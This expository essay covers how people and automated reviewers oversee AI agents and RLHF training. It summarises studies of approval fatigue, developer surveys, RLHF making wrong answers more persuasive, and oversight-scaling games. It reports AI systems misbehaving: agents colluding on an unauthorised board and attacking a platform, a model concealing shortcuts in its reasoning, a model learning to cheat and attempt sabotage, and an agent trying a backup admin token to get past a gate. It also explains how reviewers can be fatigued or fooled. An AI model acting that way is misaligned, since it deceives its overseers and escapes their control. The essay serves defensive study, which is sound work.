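If people approve too readily in the moment, they might do better by deciding beforehand. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks. The other seven went beyond them and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and publicly announcing that the user was travelling.

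One group approved or refused every action. A second decided only on actions a language model had flagged. A third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
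| Person decides on actions that a model flags | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Person sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including the rules |

The rules gave the weakest protection because people mostly put off deciding. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for private information, which would have blocked two unrequested actions and no necessary ones, though they couldn't have known that in advance.

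People with rules approved unrequested actions more often than people who saw every action (67% versus 40%). Part of the gap may arise because the people most opposed to an assistant reading their messages had chosen "never" and so were not asked. Yan also added 19 people to the group with rules after random assignment, but the results were similar without them.

The second group's result is more discouraging because the model filtered well. It flagged all seven unrequested actions and only three necessary ones, but people still approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time. They blocked no more than the first group did, although they saw fewer prompts and a much larger share of those prompts deserved a refusal.

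The group that had to approve or stop every action stopped 59.6% of the overreaching actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8, half that of the overseer assumed in the earlier calculations. The comparison is rough because it pools different people and because approving an overreaching action is not always a mistake. Yan defined overreach by the assigned task, and 88% of the first group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might appreciate. But in the group with rules, people also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for unrequested actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

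Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so an organisation that asks its staff whether they feel in control of their agents will learn little about whether they actually are in control.

### What developers check

Developers describe themselves as fairly careful. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

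About 77% of them look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Most would never give an agent access to sensitive data or full control of the machine. Checking some requests more closely is a sensible way to ration attention, but it fails when a dangerous request looks routine, as the build command with the malicious package would.

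Developers who review an agent's code carefully also don't necessarily review its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. It found that 64% often approved at least one type without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. The developers seem to see the code as their responsibility and the approval prompts as an obstacle to getting it.

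Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Without that adjustment, it might have reflected heavy users both hearing of more problems and clicking through more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

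Developers who inspect diffs, which show a file's changed lines next to the old ones, less often approved four types of action, including access to secrets and destructive commands, without checking them. These developers may simply be more careful, but it is also plausible that people check better when they can see an effect than when they have to infer it from a command.

These surveys rely on self-reports, and Dissanayake and colleagues observed that self-reports can be a poor match for behaviour. The programmers in their experiment were usually confident about the defective work they let through. Asking how thoroughly they had checked was somewhat more useful. Of the sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed another, ten rated their checking as more thorough on the one they caught. In interviews before the experiment, users described long exchanges in which they contributed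 little beyond "yes", "no" or a request to fix something, though they would look like active overseers in a log of such a session.

### Experienced users

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often, according to an Anthropic study of millions of interactions described in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. In jc-aiwiki's figures, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, and users with 750 or more do so over 40% of the time, while the rate of interruptions rises from 5% to about 9%. Growing trust may not explain all of this. The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), includes the caveat that some users may just be adjusting the default settings to suit themselves.

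These users are moving from being in the loop to being on the loop. Ignoring routine steps and intervening when something looks wrong may well be a better way to supervise the quality of the work, but not necessarily its safety. Among the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task and 54% because it had chosen a poor approach, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

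Interruptions protect less well against harmful commands than against wrong approaches. An agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach can start again, but a deletion may be over before the user has read the line reporting it. The rise in interruptions also doesn't show that experienced users object more often overall. Users who have turned off approval prompts can't refuse a step beforehand, so they can object only by interrupting.

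### When asking more makes people catch less

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as prompts accumulate. If every question uses up some attention, a harness that asks about everything may protect the user less than one that asks about less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action on the nth request is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

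The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C requests, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each further request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 70% of dangerous actions at the 40th request and 20% from the 65th on.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day and one of them, at a random point, is dangerous. If the harness asks about all 100, the reviewer will miss the dangerous one 44% of the time. Now suppose a program picks the 40 riskiest actions and lets the other 60 through. The reviewer is fresher and misses only 6% of the dangerous actions among those 40, but never sees the ones that the program let through. If the program selects the dangerous action with probability g, the total chance of a miss is

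(1 − g) + 0.06g

The chance of a miss is below 44% when g is greater than about 59%. A program that chose 40 actions at random would include the dangerous one only 40% of the time and raise the chance of a miss to 62%. Asking the person about fewer actions is therefore safer only if something other than the tired person is reasonably good at choosing which ones.

Turan ran a similar calculation on 125 commands, using a language model to score each one's risk. The harness requests approval for every command that scores above a threshold, so lowering the threshold leads to more requests.

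| Assumed capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The levels are high partly because two-thirds of the commands in this set need approval or should not run, far more than in ordinary work. Turan was the only labeller and wrote many of the commands to be difficult. The main result is that the safest share is below 100% in every row.

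An attacker can also exploit this fatigue. If the harness requires approval for about 88% of routine actions and the reviewer can handle 25 requests before tiring, an attacker who hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones gets it approved 40% of the time. If the harness requires approval for only 26% of routine actions, the attacker needs about 100 harmless ones to begin tiring the reviewer.

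Turan's model assumes the capacities, the loss of two points per request, the floor of 20% and the perfect performance of a fresh reviewer. Turan measured none of this on people, and states that the result follows from the assumptions. The model also leaves out breaks and the fact that people find dangerous items more easily when a larger share of the items they see is dangerous.

Results from Anthropic's testers are a partial check on the model. Their detection fell by more than two-thirds as prompts accumulated, as the model predicts, though testers who click quickly may also have reached more prompts. But they started at about 17%, whereas the model starts at 100% and never falls below 20%. Keeping reviewers like these fresh would raise detection by at most 12 percentage points. They would still miss most of what they missed when tired, so a harness that asks less often will not fix the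 problem by itself. Yan's second group, which saw fewer prompts and blocked no more, suggests the same, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

### One person and many agents

The fatigue model has one reviewer and one agent, but an incident in July 2026 involved about 1,200 agents. Although they were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, they communicated on an unauthorised message board, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

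Just reading the messages, at thirty seconds each, would take 583 hours, or about a week's work for fifteen people. That is expensive but possible, if somebody knows the board exists. Approving the agents' actions would be much harder. If each of 1,200 agents asked for permission only once every ten minutes, two requests would arrive every second, and at thirty seconds per request, sixty people would have to review them continuously. Each reviewer would see only a fraction of what the agents were doing together. Even a careful reviewer would also reach the wrong conclusion from the spoofed transcripts.

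### Do agents make their overseers worse?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents causes lasting damage as well as temporary fatigue, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". Applying Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants to agents, they say that people who delegate their work gradually lose the skill they need to judge it, and that beginners may never acquire it.

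Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a feedback loop that was absent from the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Companies may treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train the next version on them. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will produce agents whose work has those qualities, even if no developer intends it, and careful review will become rarer still.

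They answer three opposing views. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise during a long plan, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but point out that people seldom read explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that no display prevents exhaustion after hours of approving actions. The third is that well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that training on human preferences can't replace good oversight if the people giving the preferences are poor judges.

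The evidence for lasting damage is less complete than the evidence for fatigue. It comes from older research on automation, people's accounts of their own decline, and early findings such as a study of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of the 2026 experiments on approvals followed the same people for months. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, frequent users of agents were no worse than others at finding defects. The feedback loop is a plausible mechanism, but the paper itself calls it only "potential".

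Many of the proposed remedies would be worth adopting even if the damage were temporary. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that agents finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, which replaces dozens of interruptions with one review of visible effects. They also want organisations to rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and assign approval to someone who does not benefit from the result. That last measure would separate the user from the overseer, as a control room does. It would also deprive the overseer of their best qualification, knowing what the user wanted, unless the user wrote that down first.

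## Human ratings as a safety check in training

AI companies also rely on human judgement before releasing a model, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's comparisons of the model's answers and train the model to produce more of what people preferred. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) explains that this can improve safety because, if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, training makes it more likely. A model that rarely attempts harmful actions would also leave fewer of them for a tired user to catch at an approval prompt.

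### How ratings train a model

The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices, developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The usual assumption is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(rA − rB)

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any difference in score into a probability. Equal scores mean that raters choose A half the time. A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Fitting adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' actual choices as closely as possible.

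The original model then answers many more questions. The reward model scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People are too slow and expensive to score all these answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person would approve it, and what score the reward model gives it, which is the only one of the three that training directly raises.

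Like users who answer approval prompts, raters don't have to react in time to prevent a crash, so they can look something up or ask a colleague. In practice they often don't, and Wen and colleagues mention companies that use ratings from untrained, anonymous people who spend about a minute on each. When a rater misses a bad answer, it becomes an example of a good one and the model may go on to give similar answers to millions of people, whereas a harmful command that an agent's user misses runs once.

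### Random errors and shared ones

Raters' errors do surprisingly little damage if they are random. Suppose that raters always know which answer is better, but slips of attention flip 25% of their choices. The better answer still wins 75% of the comparisons, and the reward model gives it a lead of ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.1. More generally, if attentive raters would choose an answer with probability q and slips flip a share f of the choices, that answer wins with probability

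q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f

If f is below one half, this is above one half whenever q is, so random slips shrink the better answer's lead but can't reverse it.

Now suppose a wrong answer is so persuasive that raters prefer it 60% of the time. The reward model then scores it ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher than the right answer, and collecting more ratings only makes this result more certain.

| Ratings of the same pair | Chance that the majority is wrong if slips flip 25% of choices | Chance that the majority is wrong if 60% prefer the wrong answer |
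|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 68% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 85% |
| 101 | Less than 0.0001% | 98% |

Training can then turn a modest preference among raters into a near certainty that the model will give the answer they favored. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. If the penalty has strength β, ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(lead/β). With β at 0.1 and four raters in ten preferring the right answer, a model that originally gave the wrong answer 20% of the time would give it about 94% of the time after training.

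Companies often report how well their raters agree, but agreement can't distinguish independent errors from shared ones. The raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. If their errors were independent, each rater would be wrong about 16% of the time. The true error rate could be higher if the same persuasive answers misled many raters, because those raters would still agree with each other.

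Wen and colleagues' data suggest that shared errors can be large. When people judged whether programs were correct, their judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If only the truth connected two people's judgements, the correlation between them would be about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The rest of the correlation probably came from shared habits, since these people relied heavily on a few simple tests, on average 2.4 per program.

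Raters can also disagree without any of them making an error. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that raters hold different and often incompatible values, which the reward model has to merge into a single score. If 60% of raters want a chatbot to refuse a certain medical question and 40% want it to answer, strong training will produce a chatbot that nearly always refuses, rather than a compromise. The paper also points out that a rating records only what somebody clicked in a particular context, which is different from what they ought to prefer.

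Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, analyses ratings that are biased on only some questions. In the model, a fraction α of questions are hard, and there are two possible worlds that differ only on these. In one world, raters pick the better answer to a hard question with probability ½ + ε, and in the other with probability ½ − ε. On all other questions, their choices are coin flips and carry no information. The developers have n ratings from which to infer which world they are in. Gaikwad's theorem says that, whatever method they use, their expected loss in the less favourable world is at least

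(γ/4) × e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε)

Here γ is the loss from training the model for the wrong world. If 5% of questions are hard and ε is 0.1, this minimum loss halves with every 171 ratings. Because the minimum loss shrinks exponentially as ratings accumulate, Gaikwad's formula doesn't support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that developers need exponentially many ratings. The paper also proves that it helps to know which questions are hard. In this example, about 230 ratings on hard questions would reduce the expected loss to 1% of γ, although the developers would have to sort through some 4,600 questions to find the hard ones.

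The set-up allows a worse problem than the one in the theorem. Suppose that A is the better answer in one world and raters recognise this 60% of the time, while B is better in the other and raters recognise this only 40% of the time. Raters choose A 60% of the time in both worlds, so nobody can tell from the ratings which answer is better, however many ratings there are. The formula doesn't apply here because it assumes that the ratings differ between the worlds. Knowing that the question is hard doesn't settle it either, so somebody has to find the right answer by other means.

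### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

In an early example from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots using people's comparisons of short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Raters had preferred clips that looked like grasping, and this was an easy way to produce them. The robot had no concept of fooling anyone. Because the researchers noticed the problem, they were able to add visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

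Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF has a similar effect on language models. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and in the other, it wrote a program. The researchers knew the correct results, so they could check people's judgments against them. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

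| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they rose because wrong outputs became more convincing, not simply because training removed the obvious errors. In the first case, people's overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than guessing between two options.

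The trained models' arguments contained better-chosen or more plausibly invented evidence, and they were more consistent. The programs became harder to read, so the judges relied more on their own tests, and the faulty programs often passed all of them. The judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs as the original's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

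The models were small, even for 2024, and the time limits were tight. A typical passage takes about 15 minutes to read in full, five times as long as the judges had. People with more time would probably have caught more. But haste among the original raters can't be the whole explanation, because those who supplied the ratings in the first row of the table had no time limit.

A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), places this result in a broader pattern. It treats wordiness, flattery, misleading explanations and tampering with the evaluator as different ways to exploit the gap between the reward and what developers want. Flattery is particularly hard for ratings to correct because people like it, and rating more carefully won't remove a bias that raters sincerely hold. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which flattering models endorsed users'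 conduct more often than other people did, and users preferred and trusted these models more.

Ratings can also improve only the behaviour that raters see. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks that Anthropic had used. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, which nobody had taught it. After the researchers applied RLHF to ordinary chat conversations, the model behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A company that tested it only in conversation would have missed the remaining misbehaviour.

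### Google's penalty

In a small training run at Google, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task as intended, such as exploiting a weakness in the grading program. The penalty was not a human rating, but it put similar pressure on the model, because a shortcut was easier to penalise if the model admitted it.

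Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the results, and Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

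If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by the shortcuts the model mentioned would have seen progress, although the model was taking more of them. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often.

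Google uses the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run was small and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a large run. Nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts were still visible in the reasoning at the end, which would be enough for a monitor to notice that something was wrong.

### Does RLHF hide problems?

Some critics of RLHF think its main danger is that it hides problems. Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. RLHF makes it harder to see what goes wrong, because it removes the faults that raters notice and leaves those they overlook. The critics compare it to a software company that pays its programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's screen. Some programmers will fix the errors, but it is easier to stop the program from reporting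 them. On this view, a model can hide problems without intending to deceive or being very capable, because training selects for whatever raters miss.

Even completely successful training on human ratings lowers the share of a model's errors that raters can catch. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of error and raters recognise 70 of them. Ideal training removes those 70 and leaves 30. The model is much safer than before, but the raters' miss rate has risen from 30% to 100%. Raters and model now fail on the same cases, which is the worst form of dependence between a machine and its check.

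Defenders of RLHF reply that a model with 30 kinds of error is better than one with 100. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so whether the resulting model is safe enough depends on how many it fixes, how many it hides, and how dangerous the remaining errors are. Critics answer that companies would fix the visible problems anyway because customers complain about them. They conclude that safety research on RLHF adds little when the method works and does harm when it fails. Defenders think this overlooks the cases in between, in which research done early enough finds failures sooner or develops better ways of rating. The critics consider such cases rare, but neither side has measured how often they occur.

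Wen and colleagues' results support the mechanism critics describe but not their most sweeping conclusion. Training the model for human approval hid its errors without reducing them. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its remaining errors misled people far less, so the fault lay in the reward. Developers can use this finding where they can measure correctness, but it helps little where human approval is their only measure.

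A developer can tell whether training has fixed faults or hidden them only with a measure that doesn't share the raters' weaknesses, such as a sample of answers that experts examine without a time limit. A developer who only reads a few answers may be as impressed by them as the raters were. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* would accept training on preferences as part of an oversight system only if companies audit the raters' approvals against an independent measure.

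Planted errors may not be an adequate substitute for errors that emerge in training. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that looks for signs of wrongdoing in a model's internal activity. The detector scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, at distinguishing flawed programs from sound ones on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. It did no better than chance on the model whose misleading programs had emerged from RLHF.

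### Help for the raters

Checking answers automatically avoids human judgement, but the check has to be good. In the programming experiment, each problem came with an average of 34 tests. When the reward required passing only the two simplest, the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test that the human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. Hubinger and colleagues' model also learned to cheat in programming environments, so automating the reward does not by itself make it safe.

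Many important answers cannot be tested completely. For these, another AI model can write a critique pointing out possible errors to the rater. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2024 that such critics found more bugs than people paid to review code, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. This result is encouraging because checking a specific reported bug is usually easier than searching a whole program. Wen and colleagues caution that most studies of such help have not tested it on errors that training has made misleading, which are the ones raters most need help with.

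Developers can also let an AI model do the rating, guided by principles that people have written. This removes most of the slips caused by tiredness and makes ratings cheap. Those slips were harmless, but an AI rater may misread a slightly ambiguous principle the same way a million times, which would consistently teach the misreading to the model in training. Dung and Mai report that the method works even when the rater and the model in training start as copies of the same model. As far as they know, nobody has shown that it works when the rater is much weaker than the model it rates.

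In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Debate is meant to work because lies should be harder to defend than the truth when an equally able opponent is looking for flaws. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a text they could not read. They were right 88% of the time after judging a debate, compared with 60% without one. However, the experimenters knew the answers, and the debaters could quote from the text. A judge who knows no chemistry may be unable to choose between two experts who disagree about whether a mixture will explode, however well they argue.

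### Overseers weaker than the system they judge

If models become more capable than the people who rate them, developers may have to use weaker, trusted models to oversee stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well this works by having language models play against each other in four games. They rated each model's skill with Elo scores, as in chess. An overseer with score G beats an opponent with score H with probability

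1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so an overseer who is 400 points behind wins one game in 11. The scores for a particular game differ from a model's general ability, because some games favour the overseer. The relationship also has a floor, below which a model can't play the game at all, and a ceiling, above which extra ability no longer helps.

Engels and colleagues then calculated the chance of success for a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, until the chain reaches the strongest model. The chain succeeds only if every step does. If the gap in general ability is 400 points, but the game favours overseers enough to make the weakest overseer and the strongest model evenly matched, direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time. Adding a model of intermediate ability splits the gap into two steps. The overseer is then 200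 points ahead at each step and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the chance falls to 52%. If the game doesn't favour overseers at all, using two steps instead of one reduces the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

For the four games they tested, with a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of links, the results were these:

| Game | Overseer's task | Chance that oversight succeeds |
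|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Keep an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate did best because stronger models were better judges but not more successful debaters. A developer can therefore improve the outcome by improving the judge, at least for questions like these. In the code game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often wrote flaws that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

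Even the best of these figures is far from a safety standard. Engels and colleagues mention that US regulators require the frequency of core damage in a nuclear reactor to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year, while oversight by debate fails almost half the time. But the games are crude. The flaws in the programs were often obvious to people, and a simulated escape is very different from a real one. All the overseers were AI models, so the figures don't directly measure how well human raters would do. The measure of general ability also came from a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots, which may reward a pleasant style as well as intelligence.

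Combining several methods could lower the failure rate but, as with a second reviewer, only if the methods fail in different cases. Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a model behaving well only during training. They judged that RLHF fails under five of the conditions, and that training on AI ratings and using weak supervisors to train stronger models fail under all five as well. One of the five is that judging an answer may be no easier than producing it. A company that replaces some of its raters with an AI model and adds an AI critic may therefore have three checks that approve the same wrong answer, especially if it also trained the AI rater and the critic on human preferences.

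Debate looks more complementary to methods that read and alter a model's internal representations. In Dung and Mai's table, the only condition that defeats both is that good behaviour learned in training fails to carry over to new situations. They reached these judgements by reasoning rather than experiment and call them highly uncertain. They also knew of no leading model trained through debate.

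## Safeguards that do not depend on a person's attention

Approval prompts and ratings work only if a person judges correctly at a particular moment. Gilb advised designers not to build systems that need this, and process engineers follow his advice when they let an automatic trip shut down a plant without asking the operator. Makers of AI systems can now use similar safeguards to block a harmful action, delay it, reverse it or have another program check it. For some software, they can also prove that a particular failure will never happen.

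### Limits and sandboxes

An interlock for an AI agent has to be outside the model. A program that controls access can refuse a deletion whatever the model produces, while an instruction forbidding deletions is only more text for the model to take into account. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares written rules with an enforced gate. In one run, an agent tried to purge a calendar, and the gate refused seven times, even when the agent used an administrator's token from a backup file. The agent reported the refusals in its final message, but the gate would have protected the calendar even if nobody had read that message. The experiment is weak evidence of how much harm such gates prevent in general, because agents without a gate crossed a boundary in only 4 of 60 runs.

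A sandbox applies the same idea to a whole working area. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code's sandbox isolates commands from the network and other files, and the agent can write only in the folder where the user started it and that folder's subfolders. In such a sandbox, the agent that deleted a user's home directory because of a stray tilde would probably have received an error message instead.

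Somebody has to maintain these limits. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that uses the network breaks the isolation. Users who tire of this can widen the limits until they protect very little. Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated reviewer judges actions, therefore sets aside any standing rule that would let the agent run arbitrary programs, although Anthropic admits its list of such rules will never be complete. Even a well-maintained sandbox protects only what is outside it, so the agent can still ruin the project it is working on.

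Anthropic has also added what it calls hard denies, a category of actions that the automated reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Hard denies are weaker than a true interlock, because a language model still has to recognise that an action belongs to the category.

### Delays, undo and stopping by default

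A delay gives the overseer more time to review. Holding all of the e-mail agent's replies until the evening would make the agent nearly useless, but the researcher could hold only those to people outside her university. If 2% of its 1,200 daily replies go to outsiders, she has 24 to read, which takes 12 minutes. She no longer has to be fast, but she still has to notice what is wrong with the letter to the journalist. A colleague abroad may also wait all day for a simple answer. The delay achieves nothing if she gets into the habit of releasing all 24 without reading them.

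Undoing an action helps only if someone notices the damage and there is something left to restore. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested this on 102 tasks in which the user's request was harmless but the tool the agent had to run also destroyed a file. With no safeguard, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm. YoloFS, a system that shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo the change, reduced this to 35.3%. Nearly all the remaining harm came from runs in which the agent undid nothing. YoloFS is also supposed to let a person review the changes at the end, but these runs apparently left out that step.

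On 682 more varied tasks, some of which involved leaked credentials, undo did not reduce harm. Harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks with undo and 19.7% without any safeguard, a difference that may well be due to chance. Restoring deleted files from a copy does not make a leaked password secret again.

Designers also have to decide what happens when nobody answers. If the automated reviewer in Claude Code keeps blocking an agent's actions, the user takes over approvals, or the program ends the session if the agent is running unattended. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code also falls back on manual approval at the start of a session if the reviewer is unavailable. It does the same if a project's settings file would turn approvals off, so a user doesn't lose the protection by opening a stranger's project.

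Stopping by default leaves work unfinished. An agent that halts at 1 a.m. does nothing for the rest of the night, which tempts its user to switch the safeguard off. Stopping can also do damage, for example halfway through moving a database, so somebody has to work out beforehand in which states it is safe to stop. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation loses its unilateral control when its agents deal with those of other organisations. For example, a company that halts its ordering agent cannot halt the supplier's agent that is already filling the order.

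### Automated reviewers

In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer replaces the person who would notice and judge the system's actions. Most actions skip this review. File reads and edits inside the project proceed immediately, since the user can review the edits later through version control. Other actions go to a fast filter that answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. A slower stage then re-examines the actions the filter flagged, with the model reasoning before it answers.

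The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. This avoids a problem human raters have with persuasive answers. Anthropic also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

Adding the slower stage to the fast filter reduces false alarms but lets more overreaching actions through. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of real overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. With both stages, the rates were 17% and 0.4%. For a machine that takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, the slower stage prevents about 810 false alarms a day and lets through about one more harmful action. The slower stage is worth having unless a harmful action does more than about 780 times as much damage as a false alarm.

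False alarms do little harm here, because the agent learns why the reviewer blocked the action and usually finds another way. If each one takes ten seconds, 780 of them take about two hours. Many harmful actions do more damage than that, so the threshold is lower than it sounds. Another drawback of the stricter setting is that it returns approvals to the user sooner. Claude Code does this after twenty blocks, which the fast filter alone would reach after about 235 harmless actions and both stages together after about 5,000.

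The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The miss rate also varies greatly with the kind of case.

| Test of the reviewer in auto mode | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real overreaching actions, and ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not reported |
| Dangerous commands also shown to paid testers | 11% | Not reported |
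| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research | 12%, then 7% after improvements | Not reported |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The last row comes from an outside stress test summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The other rows are Anthropic's figures. On real actions, the reviewer has a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.6, the same value assumed for the overseer in the earlier calculations. On the ambiguous requests, its sensitivity is practically zero, because it stopped 19% of the unacceptable actions and 20% of the acceptable ones.

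This is partly because edits inside the project bypass the reviewer. But even among the actions that reached it, the reviewer stopped 30% of the unacceptable ones and 32% of the acceptable ones. The test used an earlier version and deliberately vague requests. Even so, a company can't assume that a miss rate measured on clear cases will hold when an employee types a vague request such as "clean up the old stuff".

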